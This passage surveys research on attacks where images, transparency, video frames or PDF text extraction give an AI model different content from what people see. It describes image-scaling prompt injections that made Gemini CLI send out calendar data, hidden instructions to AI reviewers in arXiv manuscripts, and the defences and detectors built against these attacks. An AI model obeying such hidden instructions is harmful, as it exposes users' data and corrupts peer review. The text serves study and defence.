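*Area scaling* divides the source image into blocks and replaces each block with the average of its pixels, so every pixel has equal weight. Suppose a block of 16 pixels has a uniform brightness of 200 and the attacker wants the output pixel to be 50. Under nearest-neighbour scaling the attacker only has to change one pixel, but under area scaling they have to reduce the block's total brightness by 16 × 150 = 2,400, for instance by turning 12 of its 16 pixels black. The hidden picture can still reach the model, but it will also be visible to people viewing the full-size image.

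Quiring and colleagues tested area scaling against attackers who adapted to it. The altered images always produced the target label, but the changes overwrote much of the source picture and always left parts of the target visible. The researchers measured, in decibels, how closely each altered image resembled its source, counting values above 25 as a strong match and values below 15 as a failed attempt to hide the changes. Their two attacks averaged 8.6 and 6.7 decibels. When the attacker could choose a source that already resembled the target, the averages rose to 16 and 12, but the target was still visible.

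*Anti-aliasing* also makes the resizer use more source pixels, though it may weight them unequally. Lohn tested it in TensorFlow, where it was off by default. Without it, Inception's label matched the hidden picture in 86.6% of the altered images and the visible one in 0.2%. With it, the label matched the visible picture in 82.1% and the hidden one in 0.3%. Turning on anti-aliasing reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 86.9% to 85.0% for Inception and from 71.3% to 69.0% for VGG16, probably because it blurs the image slightly. Lohn says it can also make resizing large images orders of magnitude slower. Lohn's attack did not adapt to the defence, so these results are weaker evidence of security than the tests of area scaling.

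Averaging also leaves traces of the attack in the small image, which may stop the model from recognising the sheep even though it no longer receives a wolf. Quiring and colleagues therefore proposed repairing the image before resizing it. The defender knows which pixels the resizer will use, so a filter can replace each one with a value from the pixels around it, leaving out any others the attacker might have changed. One version uses the median of these surrounding pixels, and another picks one of them at random.

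Both filters stopped all the attacks in the set that were not adapted to them. The median filter also restored the classifier's original prediction in at least 99.6% of cases and preserved the prediction for about 99% of unaltered images. The random filter was faster but less accurate, preserving 89% to 98% of predictions on unaltered images, depending on the library and algorithm. Attacks adapted to the median filter had to change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood before they began to work, and changing 20% already left obvious marks.

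### Detecting the attack

A resizer that blocks an attack does not report it. This matters most for training data, whose owner may want to find and remove altered images. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), Quiring and Rieck used scaling to hide a backdoor, a pattern that makes a trained model give an answer the attacker chose. Their pattern was a small black square that appeared in the corner of a training image only after shrinking. Hiding the square did not make the backdoor less effective.

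A simple way to detect an altered image is to shrink it, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. An ordinary photograph becomes blurred but stays recognisable, whereas an altered one turns into a different picture. Xiao and colleagues proposed comparing the brightness distributions of the two versions, or the positions of pixels of each brightness. Quiring and Rieck found that neither comparison detected the black square, because it changed too little of the image.

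*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) combines the shrink-and-enlarge comparison with two other tests. One applies a filter that brings out hidden pixels, and the other checks for unusual peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly each wave contributes to the picture. The system flags an image if most of the tests do. Kim and colleagues chose the thresholds on one set of photographs and tested them on another, with 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 altered images. The system was 99.9% accurate when the defender knew the attacker's algorithm and 99.8% accurate when the defender did not. On an ordinary PC, the check took less than 174 milliseconds on average.

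In the 2023 study of detection, Quiring and two co-authors got much worse results from parts of this system. The frequency test was 50% accurate, no better than guessing, although Kim and colleagues had reported 98.9%. One reason is that the test flags any extra peak as suspicious, and regular patterns such as a car's radiator grille naturally produce peaks. The shrink-and-enlarge comparison did better, reaching 98.5% with one of the measures that Kim and colleagues had recommended.

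The 2023 study replaced the frequency test with one that looks for peaks in specific places. An image-scaling attack changes pixels on a regular grid whose spacing depends on the scaling ratio, so the defender can calculate where the peaks should be. When the attack replaced the whole picture, one version of this test detected it with 100% accuracy and no false alarms. The best test that compared pixels directly reached 99.8%. Small local changes such as the black square were harder to detect, with a best accuracy of 90%.

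Attackers who knew about the frequency tests could evade them. By weakening the telltale peaks, they reduced the accuracy of one test from almost 100% to 63%. This also lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 84%. An attack counted as successful if the classifier's five most likely labels matched those of the original attack image. For local changes, detection accuracy fell from 87% to 49% with almost no loss of attack success. Comparing pixels should be harder to evade, because enlarging an image uses every pixel, leaving the attacker nowhere to hide a second picture. The researchers supported this argument by inspecting the libraries' code and citing earlier tests of the filters, but did not run a new attack against these comparisons. They recommend both kinds of test, together with a resizer or filter that prevents the attack.

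### When the attacker also exploits the model

These defences assume that the attacker wants to deliver a different picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) considers an attacker who only wants the classifier to give a wrong answer. Such an attacker can combine an adversarial example with image scaling. The shrunken picture still looks like the original but contains small changes that mislead the classifier. Those changes are less noticeable at full size because the resizer skips pixels.

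Gao and colleagues tested the median and random filters from Quiring and colleagues and the three detection tests from *Decamouflage*. Four of these five defences failed to remove the advantage that scaling gave the attacker. The median filter works well when the target differs greatly from the source, because the attacker then has to change many pixels to move the median far enough. Moving the median slightly requires changing far fewer pixels. The shrink-and-enlarge comparison could not distinguish the altered images from ordinary ones, and the altered images did not produce the peaks that the frequency test counts.

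In one test, a median filter removed most, but not all, of the extra risk from the resizer. An attack counted as successful if it caused a wrong label while keeping its changes below a set size, adjusted for image resolution. With 20,000 queries to the system, an attack that targeted only the classifier and ignored scaling succeeded 53% of the time. An attack that exploited the undefended resizer succeeded 90% of the time, and the median filter reduced this to 67%.

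The attack also worked on Tencent's commercial service. With 3,000 queries per image, which cost $1.18, it succeeded on 51.7% of images, compared with 21.8% for the version that did not exploit scaling. This test allowed more visible changes than the previous one, so the percentages from the two tests are not directly comparable.

The random filter was the only defence that Gao and colleagues could not get around, even with full access to the model. On average, picking a neighbouring pixel at random has the same effect as weighting all of them equally, so the filter turns any resizer into something close to area scaling. Gao and colleagues advise developers to use a resizer that is robust by design instead of adding a defence in front of a vulnerable one. In an existing product, changing the resizer may reduce accuracy or require developers to retrain the model. Kim and colleagues had earlier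 cited compatibility as a reason to prefer detection.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones because the studies assume different attackers. Quiring and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything about the resizer and the defence and could choose any pictures, but required the attack to work without knowledge of the model. *Decamouflage* varied what the defender knew about the attack and did not test attackers who adapted to its defence. Gao and colleagues' attacker did not know how the model worked, but could send it thousands of images, observe the labels and infer how the system resized and filtered them. The 2023 detection study excluded this attack because the attack depends on the model. Quiring and colleagues' claim that their filters prevent "all possible attack variants" is therefore reasonable for attacks that deliver an unrelated picture, but too broad for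 a system that also has a vulnerable classifier.

Even a uniform resizer guarantees only that the small picture is a fair average of the large one. An image can still show different things at different sizes, like a mosaic of photographs that forms a face when seen from a distance. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) studies images in which text becomes readable only at low resolution. In a test on one vision-language model, the attack success rate was 67% to 69% with generic preprocessing and 68% with no defence, under the study's own scoring rubric.

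## Image scaling in current multimodal systems

An image classifier outputs a label, so an attacker who hides a picture in its input can at most cause a wrong label. A vision-language model also processes text in images and outputs sentences, so the hidden content can be a written instruction. If the model has tools, the attacker can instruct it to take an action.

*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested several models on a picture of a tiger with a plainly visible sentence telling them not to describe it. All the models could recognise the sentence, but only the larger ones, including Llava-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4o, followed it correctly. This suggests that a stronger model can be easier to manipulate, because following written instructions is part of what makes it useful.

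Trail of Bits notes that fixed input sizes are less common in newer models, although the software around those models may still shrink large images. How much an attacker can hide now depends on the product and the size of the upload.

### The Trail of Bits demonstrations

In August 2025 the firm published images containing instructions that became readable only when the images were shrunk. The attack worked on Gemini CLI, Google's developer platform Vertex AI, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. The firm first submitted test patterns to each product and examined the distortions to find out how it resized images. An image made for one product's resizer may fail on another's. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but the firm did not report success rates.

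The automatic approval in the Gemini CLI demonstration came from the configuration for Zapier, a service that links web applications and gave the agent access to the calendar. Gemini CLI communicated with Zapier through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. Zapier's default configuration set the "trust" option to true. According to the Gemini CLI documentation, this option skips every confirmation for that server and is off by default, so users who accepted Zapier's configuration lost a protection they would normally have.

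Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* describes another safeguard in Google's tool, which does not connect to MCP servers while the user is working in an untrusted folder. This would have blocked the route to the calendar, but trusting a folder restores the connection, and a trusted folder can still contain a hostile image. Neither safeguard changes how the tool resizes images.

Google has declined to fix at least one other flaw involving hidden content. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) describes instructions hidden as invisible characters in emails and calendar invitations. Google dismissed the flaw as social engineering. That decision concerned text, so it does not show how Google regards image scaling.

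### How often hidden content succeeds

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tried to automate the attack. Their program alters an image, then uses the model's reply to adjust it again. The abstract reports a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that do not adapt. All the tests used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 20 images. The results section instead reports 87 successes in 100 trials for one search method and 91 in 100 for another, and contains no results for the non-adaptive attacks.

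*Chameleon* is weak evidence for any particular success rate, partly because it defines success loosely. The paper counts a trial as successful if it achieved "the injected prompt or adversarial goal", and it reports identical percentages for trials in which the model gave an unintended classification or response. Some successes may therefore be ordinary misclassifications in which the model never read a hidden instruction. The paper calls the image changes imperceptible but describes no test with human viewers. Its distance measure implies a typical change of about 18 to 22 brightness levels out of 255, which people might well notice as grain. The query counts are also puzzling. The simpler method needed 23.4 rounds on average and queried the model in every round, yet the paper reports about 12.5 queries per trial.

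In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues defined success more strictly. They generated textured scenes, such as woven baskets and snowy forests, in which broad patterns of light and dark formed words. They combined 30 short instructions with 10 kinds of scene to make 300 images of 512 by 512 pixels, and fixed this set before testing it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash.

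Each model described every image twice, once at full size and once shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A separate model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the descriptions with the hidden text. An attack counted as a success only if the text appeared in the description of the shrunken image but not in that of the full-size one. The average success rate was 58.75%, ranging from 54.33% for Gemini to 62.67% for Qwen. The average fell to 17.68% when the researchers shrank the same images to 128 pixels per side, 6.85% at 224 pixels and 5.60% at 336.

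The researchers describe the 64-pixel width, about the size of an icon, as a stress test. The A4 scan in the earlier example was still more than 900 pixels wide after shrinking. The model's description of the full-size image is also an imperfect substitute for what the user sees, because a person might notice words that the model failed to mention. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the text is invisible to people.

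The study also tested two agents on a task on a web page that contained the images. The page had ordinary controls and ten elements that represented the attacker's goals. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases and took an action relevant to the attack in 4.00%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%. The baseline rates for these actions were 2.33% and 1.67% respectively, so the increase was five or six cases in 300 for each agent. The task told the agents to look for hidden text, which probably inflated the reporting rates, but they still seldom acted on it.

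| Test | How the attacker prepared the images | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, Gemini CLI | For the product's own resizer | The agent sent out calendar data | Demonstrated, no rate |
| Zeeshan and Satti | Adjusted after each reply from the model | The attack met its goal, loosely defined | 87% and 91% |
| Zhao and colleagues, four models | Fixed before the test | The model reported the text at 64 pixels but not at 512 | 58.75% |
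| Zhao and colleagues, two web agents | Fixed before the test | The agent took an action relevant to the attack | 4.00% and 3.67% |

These results are compatible because the 58.75% figure measures recovery and the 4% figure measures action, which are different stages of an attack. Gemini CLI completed all three stages in a demonstration where the firm had tailored the image to the resizer and no confirmation was required.

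The images also exploit different properties of resizing. The Trail of Bits images depend on the pixels that a particular resizer weights most heavily, so they can work even when a large upload is still fairly large after shrinking. The images from Zhao and colleagues depend on fine texture blurring away to leave a coarse pattern, and reducing 512 pixels to 336, a ratio of only about 1.5, preserves much of that texture.

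The measured success rate can also depend on how attacks are judged. In a separate test of defences, Zhao and colleagues used two judging models to score the same 70 attacks, run without defences. The success rate was 61.4% under the more lenient rules and 15.7% when the judge required an exact match.

### Ignored transparency

Resizing is not the only step that can give a person and a model different pictures. PNG and several other formats can store a fourth value for each pixel alongside red, green and blue. This value, called *alpha*, sets the pixel's opacity from 0 (transparent) to 1 (opaque). An image viewer blends the pixel with the background behind it:

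P = α · C + (1 − α) · B,

where C is the stored colour, B is the background colour and P is the colour on the screen. Many programs that prepare images for models discard alpha and pass on C alone. A fully transparent white pixel then looks black to someone with a black background but reaches the model as white.

*Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024) gives early examples of images that look different to a person than to a model. In one image, a person saw a stock chart with a strong upward trend, while GPT-4 Vision described a falling one. In another, a person saw a satellite view of a motorway, while Google's Gemini described a mushroom cloud.

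*AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) examined 80 open-source and 20 commercial image-recognition systems and found that most discarded the alpha channel. Bard (Gemini's predecessor) and Google's Cloud Vision instead added a black or white background. This may not solve the problem, because the user's image viewer may add a different colour. In demonstrations described in *Exposing AI Oversights*, an article from the researchers' university, UTSA, Bard describes a city skyline as a dog catching a frisbee, and ChatGPT interprets an X-ray of a healthy hand as a dislocated one. According to the article, the researchers were working with Google, Amazon and Microsoft on mitigations.

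All 20 participants in a test identified the attack images as the harmless pictures they were meant to resemble. Xia and Chen report 100% attack success across 6,500 images, but the exceptions they describe show that the result depends on how each system handles the alpha channel. The attack is limited to greyscale content and leaves a gap in the distribution of pixel brightness. A detector that looked for this gap caught all the attack images.

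Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, applied the idea to video. They report a success rate of 100% "across all scenarios", but the detailed results vary. For five object detectors, the figure means that the detected objects always matched the hidden video better than any other candidate. Open-VCLIP, a model that assigns labels to videos, ranked the hidden video's label first in 71.56% of 6,660 cases and the visible video's label first in 0.06%. In the rest, it ranked another label first. The evidence for Gemini 2.0 Flash consists of three examples.

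Yi and colleagues recommend blending each frame with a black background, as many video players do, before the model processes it. But in their survey, YouTube's player used grey and the iPhone's photo viewer used white, so no single colour reproduces every user's view. A product could avoid the mismatch by blending the frame once and giving the result to both the user and the model.

### Frames the model never receives

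Hidden text and ignored transparency add content to the model's view that the user does not see, while video sampling can remove content that the user does see. To save computation, many video models process only a few frames, often at regular intervals. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* that sampling 16 frames from a two-minute video leaves gaps of about eight seconds. A scene lasting several seconds can fall entirely within one of these gaps, although anyone watching would see it. In Liu and Ming's terms, this is a failure of completeness, while hidden text is a failure of soundness.

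Cao and colleagues inserted short violent, criminal or pornographic clips into ordinary videos and asked five open models whether the videos contained such material. The models wrongly answered no in 99% of cases for violence, 91% for crime and 100% for pornography. One of the five selects key frames instead of sampling at regular intervals, and it did no better.

Sampling explains only some of the failures. Cao and colleagues also tested videos in which the harmful material appeared in every frame, either in a corner or as a semi-transparent layer, so no choice of frames could have missed it. Average omission rates were still between 76% and 98%. The image encoder alone recognised harmful videos much more often than the complete model did. Some failures therefore occurred inside the model, after it had received the evidence. Sampling more frames would close the gaps between frames but would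 not fix these failures. The researchers did not test proprietary models.

### Defences

Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. This removes the mismatch if the product does no further resizing. However, users must shrink large photographs before uploading them, and the limit does not help with PDF pages, which the service renders itself.

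The firm also argues against searching for the least vulnerable resizing algorithm, whereas Gao and colleagues recommend a resizer that is robust by design. Such a resizer counters attacks on a few sampled pixels, but not the coarse patterns in Zhao and colleagues' images.

Trail of Bits recommends showing users a preview of the image the model receives, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. This could reveal hidden text. It could also expose a transparency mismatch if the product discards alpha before displaying the preview. For video, the preview would show the sampled frames. The preview has to come from the end of the ingestion path, because an application's own copy does not show later processing by a remote service. A browser may also resize the preview, making it differ from what the model receives. Trail of Bits did not test how often people notice hidden instructions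 in a preview, and no one sees the preview when an agent opens an image on its own.

ScaleGuard, a detector by Zhao and colleagues, automates the comparison. It reads the text in the 512-pixel image and in nine smaller versions, one for each combination of three sizes and three resizing algorithms. It rejects the image if text that is absent from the 512-pixel version appears consistently in the smaller ones. In a test with 70 attack images and one target model, ScaleGuard rejected 28 images and reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. The researchers then retrained the attack once, using images that had evaded the detector. On 40 new images, ScaleGuard reduced the adapted attack's success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%.

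ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the first test, but with a sample that small the true rate of false alarms could still be around 4%, which would be a nuisance in a busy product. The researchers tested it only on their own kind of attack, and they did not measure the delay caused by examining ten versions of every image. An image made for one product's resizer and output size might reveal nothing in the nine versions that ScaleGuard checks, so a developer would do better to include a version made with the product's real resizer.

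Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive tool call. This defence does not depend on finding the hidden content. At the Black Hat Europe conference, Trail of Bits also recommended the action selector pattern, which limits the model to a fixed set of permitted actions. Both measures apply equally to scaling, transparency and text in plain sight, provided that the attacker cannot switch them off. Attackers have already bypassed confirmation in other coding agents by changing configuration settings. Confirmation also offers no protection when the harm lies in the answer itself, as with the reversed stock chart or the X-ray of a healthy hand, because a misleading answer requires no tool call.

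## PDF text extraction and what the reader does not see

A user and a model can get different text from the same PDF, even if no program resizes or alters the page, because viewers and text extractors rely on different information in the file.

### Why drawing and extraction can disagree

A PDF viewer uses each numeric code on a page to find the matching *glyph*, an outline stored in the font, and fills the outline with colour. It can do this without identifying the letter.

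A text extractor has to identify the character that each code in a PDF represents. According to Liu and Ming, the PDF standard, ISO 32000, gives it three methods to try in order. If the font has a table that maps codes to Unicode, the international numbering of characters, the extractor uses that. If there is no table, it infers the characters from the font's glyph names. If there are no usable names either, it treats each code as a Unicode number. Extractors handle the last two steps differently, so a font with missing information can yield different text in different programs.

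PDF also lets an author attach replacement text to part of a page for screen readers and copy-and-paste to use. Some extractors return this text instead of the words drawn on the page, while others ignore it.

None of these steps involves the glyph's shape, so a table can map the code for a glyph that looks like an R to the letter A. The viewer draws an R, most extractors return an A, and the standard does not require the two to match. Liu and Ming do not consider this a defect, because the separate text information lets people search documents with unusual fonts and makes documents accessible to people who use screen readers.

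### Masked fonts and document loaders

Before language models read PDFs, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) made fonts that paired character codes with the wrong glyphs, so the page showed one word and the extractor returned another. Their paper, *PDF Mirage*, describes using these fonts against three kinds of online service that extracted text from PDFs.

Some academic conferences assign reviewers automatically by comparing the frequent words in a submission with those in each reviewer's publications. An author could mask a few words to send a paper to a friendly reviewer. Markwood and colleagues rebuilt the INFOCOM conference's assignment system, using 2,094 papers by 114 committee members of a security conference as the reviewers' publications. They tested the attack on 100 other papers and, in one example, steered a paper to three chosen reviewers.

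Their second target was Turnitin, a plagiarism detector. A student could put meaningless text behind a readable copied essay, but the resulting similarity score of zero would look suspicious because honest essays share common phrases. The researchers therefore masked only part of the text in ten published papers, aiming for scores of 5% to 15%.

They also submitted five well-known papers, masked in the same way, to four search engines. Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo indexed the masked text and kept it. Google also indexed the papers, but the attack failed there and Google later removed them.

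These services avoided optical character recognition (OCR) because it was slow. Markwood and colleagues proposed a faster check that draws each distinct character in each font once, runs OCR on it and compares the result with the stored character code. This requires checking 100 to 2,000 characters instead of the 50,000 to 75,000 in a whole document. Similar-looking letters, such as p and the Icelandic þ, caused false alarms until the researchers added a list of acceptable matches. The check detects masked fonts, but it would miss white text on a white page because every glyph matches its code.

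*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) examined the same stage in retrieval-augmented generation, where a data loader extracts the text from each file for the system to split and index. The study automated 19 techniques for covertly adding content to a file or obscuring what it contains, and tested them on Word, HTML and PDF files with five popular loaders. Across 357 scenarios, 74.4% of the attacks succeeded.

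That figure comes from tests of the loaders, so it covers delivery, not what a model did with the text. It also combines three file formats, so the rate for PDFs alone may differ. Castagnaro and colleagues also reported high success rates against six complete retrieval systems, including NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

### Hidden instructions in submitted papers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public archive of academic papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) confirmed the report and identified 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had found. The manuscripts hid the instructions using white text and microscopic letters. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other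 three supplied an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and minor weaknesses to mention.

Lin found the papers by searching for known phrases, so he would have missed instructions worded differently. Authors could also have hidden instructions in the copy they sent to a conference and removed them before posting the paper publicly. The count is therefore a minimum and a poor measure of how common the practice was. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers.

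Lin does not report that any of these instructions changed a decision. One experiment that Lin cites found that injected text could raise a paper's average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, however, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke rules against AI use. Lin rejects this defence because a trap could have asked for something that did not benefit the author, such as a review of a different paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took a similar view in a 2025 statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), comparing these authors to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who is not allowed to take one.

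The same statement accepted hidden prompts that only detect AI use, and the organisers used them in 2026. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) says they hid instructions in submitted PDFs to subtly influence any review an LLM wrote. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports a claim by Shah, who led the effort, that it identified hundreds of reviewers using AI against the rules. ICML rejected just under 500 papers over violations of the policy.

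This is good evidence that hidden text in PDFs was still reaching models in early 2026 and that the models often followed it. The reviewers had chosen their own AI tools and were using them for real work. The evidence doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used an LLM without leaving a trace. ICML describes the measure as easy to circumvent and likely to catch only careless reviewers who copied the model's output directly.

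ICML (2026) forbids authors from using prompt injection and runs detectors to enforce this, but it does not penalise the same technique when the prompt only detects LLM reviewers. Detecting hidden text is not enough to apply this rule, because someone must also read the text and judge its purpose.

### Four kinds of extraction gap

The papers Lin found all used hidden text. Liu and Ming tried to find every kind of split-view PDF, in which the extracted text differs in meaning from the rendered page. They call each reproducible mechanism that causes such a difference an extraction gap.

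Liu and Ming started from a machine-readable catalogue of PDF objects and the values that the standard allows. A language model suggested places where programs might interpret the rules differently, and they treated these suggestions only as hypotheses to test. They generated 532 groups of test files and ran them through several open-source PDF programs, much as the ZIP researchers had done with archives. The programs produced different pictures or text for 154 groups, including 72 where the text differed. Many of these differences had the same cause, so Liu and Ming merged them and kept only those where the page still looked right, which left 25 extraction gaps. They found no close counterpart to 14 of these in earlier attacks on PDFs, and they do not claim that the list is complete.

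The gaps fall into four families. In *semantic override* (3 gaps), a font's mapping table or replacement text in the file gives the extractor different characters from those shown on the page. In one illustration, the page shows "SAFE" and the extractor returns "FRAUD".

*Hidden semantic injection* (11 gaps) covers text that the extractor returns but a person reading the PDF cannot see. The text may be transparent, too small to read, outside the page, behind another object or on a layer that is switched off. Many extractors collect the character codes without checking whether the text would be visible on the page.

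In a *reading-order split*, a PDF extractor returns text in a different order from the one a person reads. This can happen because each piece of text in a PDF has its own coordinates, so the order in the file need not match the order on the page. Suppose a page has six items in two columns and a person reads across the rows: A, B, C, D, E, F. If the file stores the left column first, an extractor that follows the file order returns A, C, E, B, D, F. No item is missing, but a label may now be next to the wrong value.

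In a *font-decoding split* (8 gaps), the font lacks some of the information that an extractor needs. Viewers still draw the right glyphs, but each extractor guesses the letters by its own fallback rules. One program may extract "ABC" as "CAB" while another extracts it correctly. Some programs read the codes in pairs and return Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. An attacker has less control over the extracted text than with an override, because the result depends on the extractor's fallback rule.

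Hidden-text filters remove text that an extractor returns but a viewer would not show. They can help only with the second family, because the pages in the other three contain no invisible text. A cruder check that only compares which words occur on the page and in the extracted text may also fail, because reordered text will pass.

### What extractors and commercial services returned

Liu and Ming first tested the extractors without a language model. They made a one-page PDF containing a harmless marker for each of the 25 gaps and ran the files through 16 PDF processing stacks (programs or combinations of programs). Ten stacks could both draw a page and extract its text, so the researchers could compare each stack's text with its own picture of the page. The other six only produced text.

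Each of the 25 gaps caused a mismatch in at least one stack. Among the ten programs that draw pages as well as extract text, Adobe Acrobat exposed the fewest gaps, at 9, and the open-source engine PDFium the most, at 22. Acrobat's result is slightly flattering because it failed to export text from several of the font-decoding files, and the researchers did not count those failures as exposures. The text-only stacks ranged from 10 gaps for LlamaParse, a service built for LLM applications, to 20 for PyPDF, a widely used Python library.

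The researchers then tested whether the altered text changed a model's answers. They wrote realistic one-page documents, such as a short news story about a library reopening, and used each gap in at least one of them. In some documents, the extracted text contained a false claim, and the researchers asked for a summary. In others, it contained a wrong answer to a simple question. Eleven of the gaps could be used both ways, making 36 documents in total. Before testing, the researchers inspected each page in ten PDF programs to confirm that the false content was not visible.

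In March 2026 they submitted these documents to seven commercial services through the official APIs, ten times each. They counted a gap as exposed if the false claim or answer appeared in at least one of the ten responses, and did not count summaries that only warned about hidden text. The number of exposed gaps ranged from 12 of 25 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4.

One success in ten trials is a generous criterion, but most of the combinations that met it succeeded far more often. Of the 69 combinations of gap and service that produced a false summary, 65 did so in at least eight of ten trials. For questions, 96 of 100 combinations succeeded at least that often. Ten trials are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even where all ten succeeded, the 95% confidence interval runs from 72% to 100%.

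The researchers also repeated the tests with the gaps removed, leaving the visible text and the prompts unchanged. They ran the 36 clean documents five times on each of the seven services, and none of the 1,260 runs produced the false claim or answer. The errors in the main test therefore came from the gaps, not from bad guesses by the models or scoring mistakes.

None of the documents contained instructions for the model, so the results do not indicate how often an agent would obey an instruction delivered this way. A model that reliably ignores instructions in documents could still repeat a false claim from one, because the user asked it to use the document's contents.

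The services were vulnerable to different gaps. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to all 14 gaps in the semantic override and hidden-text families. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 was vulnerable to all 11 hidden-text gaps but only one of the eight font-decoding gaps. Alibaba's Qwen-Long was vulnerable to all three reading-order gaps, which suggests that its extractor reads text in the order it is stored in the file. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 resisted four of the hidden-text gaps but none of the semantic overrides.

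### Different routes to the same model

A customer can often reach the same model through its developer's API, a cloud company's hosting service or a web chat site. Liu and Ming repeated the test on several of these routes. The table gives the number of gaps, out of 25, that each one exposed.

| Model | Official API | Cloud host | Web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
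| Grok 4.2 | 17 | not tested | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | not tested | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | not tested | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 | not tested | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | not tested | 14 |

GPT-5.4 accessed through Azure was no longer vulnerable to text outside the page, tiny and nearly invisible text, text flattened to zero height, or one of the reading-order splits. Attacks using semantic overrides and most font-decoding gaps still worked. Sonnet 4.6 had as many gaps through Amazon as through Anthropic directly, so moving to a cloud host does not necessarily reduce the number of gaps.

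Web chat was sometimes safer than the API and sometimes less safe. Gemini's result of zero is consistent with a service that reads these short documents as page images, without giving the model the extracted text. The Qwen row compares two models, because Qwen-Long was available only through the API and the web test used Qwen 3.5. The other rows use the same nominal model for both.

The researchers also compared models of different sizes and generations from two developers, using the official APIs. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all exposed the same 15 gaps, although they range from a small, cheap model to a much more capable one. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 both exposed the same 21. GPT-5.5 exposed 18, because it closed the gaps for off-page, tiny and flattened text, three of the four that Azure's route had also closed.

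Liu and Ming conclude that exposure depends mainly on the ingestion path. This is an inference, since they could not look inside the services, but three models of such different ability are unlikely to have independently misread exactly the same files. These counts describe the services in the first half of 2026 and may no longer hold, because a vendor can change its extractor without renaming the model.

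Running a model on one's own computer does not avoid the problem. Ollama and LM Studio, desktop applications that run local models, include their own PDF extractors. For these applications, the researchers checked whether the altered text entered the model's input, not whether it changed the answer, so the results are only roughly comparable with those for the commercial services. The altered text entered the input for 16 gaps in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. Both applications resisted two of the three semantic overrides because they ignore replacement text, an accessibility feature. LM Studio also timed out on three of the font-decoding files.

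Extractors differ consistently enough to be identified by their output. A four-page test document produced a different result in each of the 16 stacks from the first experiment. An auditor could use such a document to find out how a product processes PDFs, and an attacker could use it to choose a gap that works on that product. With a commercial service, the result reveals only the type of extractor, because later steps may clean or divide the text. A product's own description of its processing can also be misleading. Kimi's web chat once displayed a log of the Python library PyPDF2 but gave an answer that did not match that library's output.

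Liu and Ming reported the gaps to all seven vendors before submitting their paper. Discussions were still under way when it appeared.

### Filters and scanners

OpenDataLoader, one of the six text-only stacks, advertises a filter for hidden prompt injections in PDFs. In its tested configuration, it removed tiny text, flattened text and text on disabled layers. It let through the other eight kinds of hidden text, one semantic override and two reading-order splits.

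Kimi's service also appears to filter hidden text. It dropped most hidden paragraphs in the summary test, but in the question test it usually kept a few hidden characters attached to a visible answer. Removing whole paragraphs would protect summaries better than account numbers or dates, which a few extra characters can make wrong.

Other tools examine the text after extraction. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, looks for wording typical of prompt injections. *CrackedPDFs* reports that PromptGuard caught only 25% of the hidden instructions in a test set of 2,919 PDFs. The extractor has already discarded each item's colour, size and position, so the classifier has no information about whether a reader could see the text. A tool that looks for instructions is also not designed to flag false claims such as those in Liu and Ming's documents.

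The benchmark's researchers trained a detector on both the file's structure and its extracted text. It caught 971 of the 973 PDFs with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones (4%). Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.960 out of 1. A detector that used only structure scored at most 0.651. A simple model that used only text scored perfectly, but the researchers discounted this result because the model had learned to recognise phrases that their software had added to the attack files.

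All the documents were synthetic single pages from 14 templates, so the 4% may not carry over to ordinary PDFs. The detector also depended on having seen similar attacks. After the researchers removed acrostics, in which particular letters of a text spell out a message, from its training data, it ranked an acrostic attack above a harmless version of the same document only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

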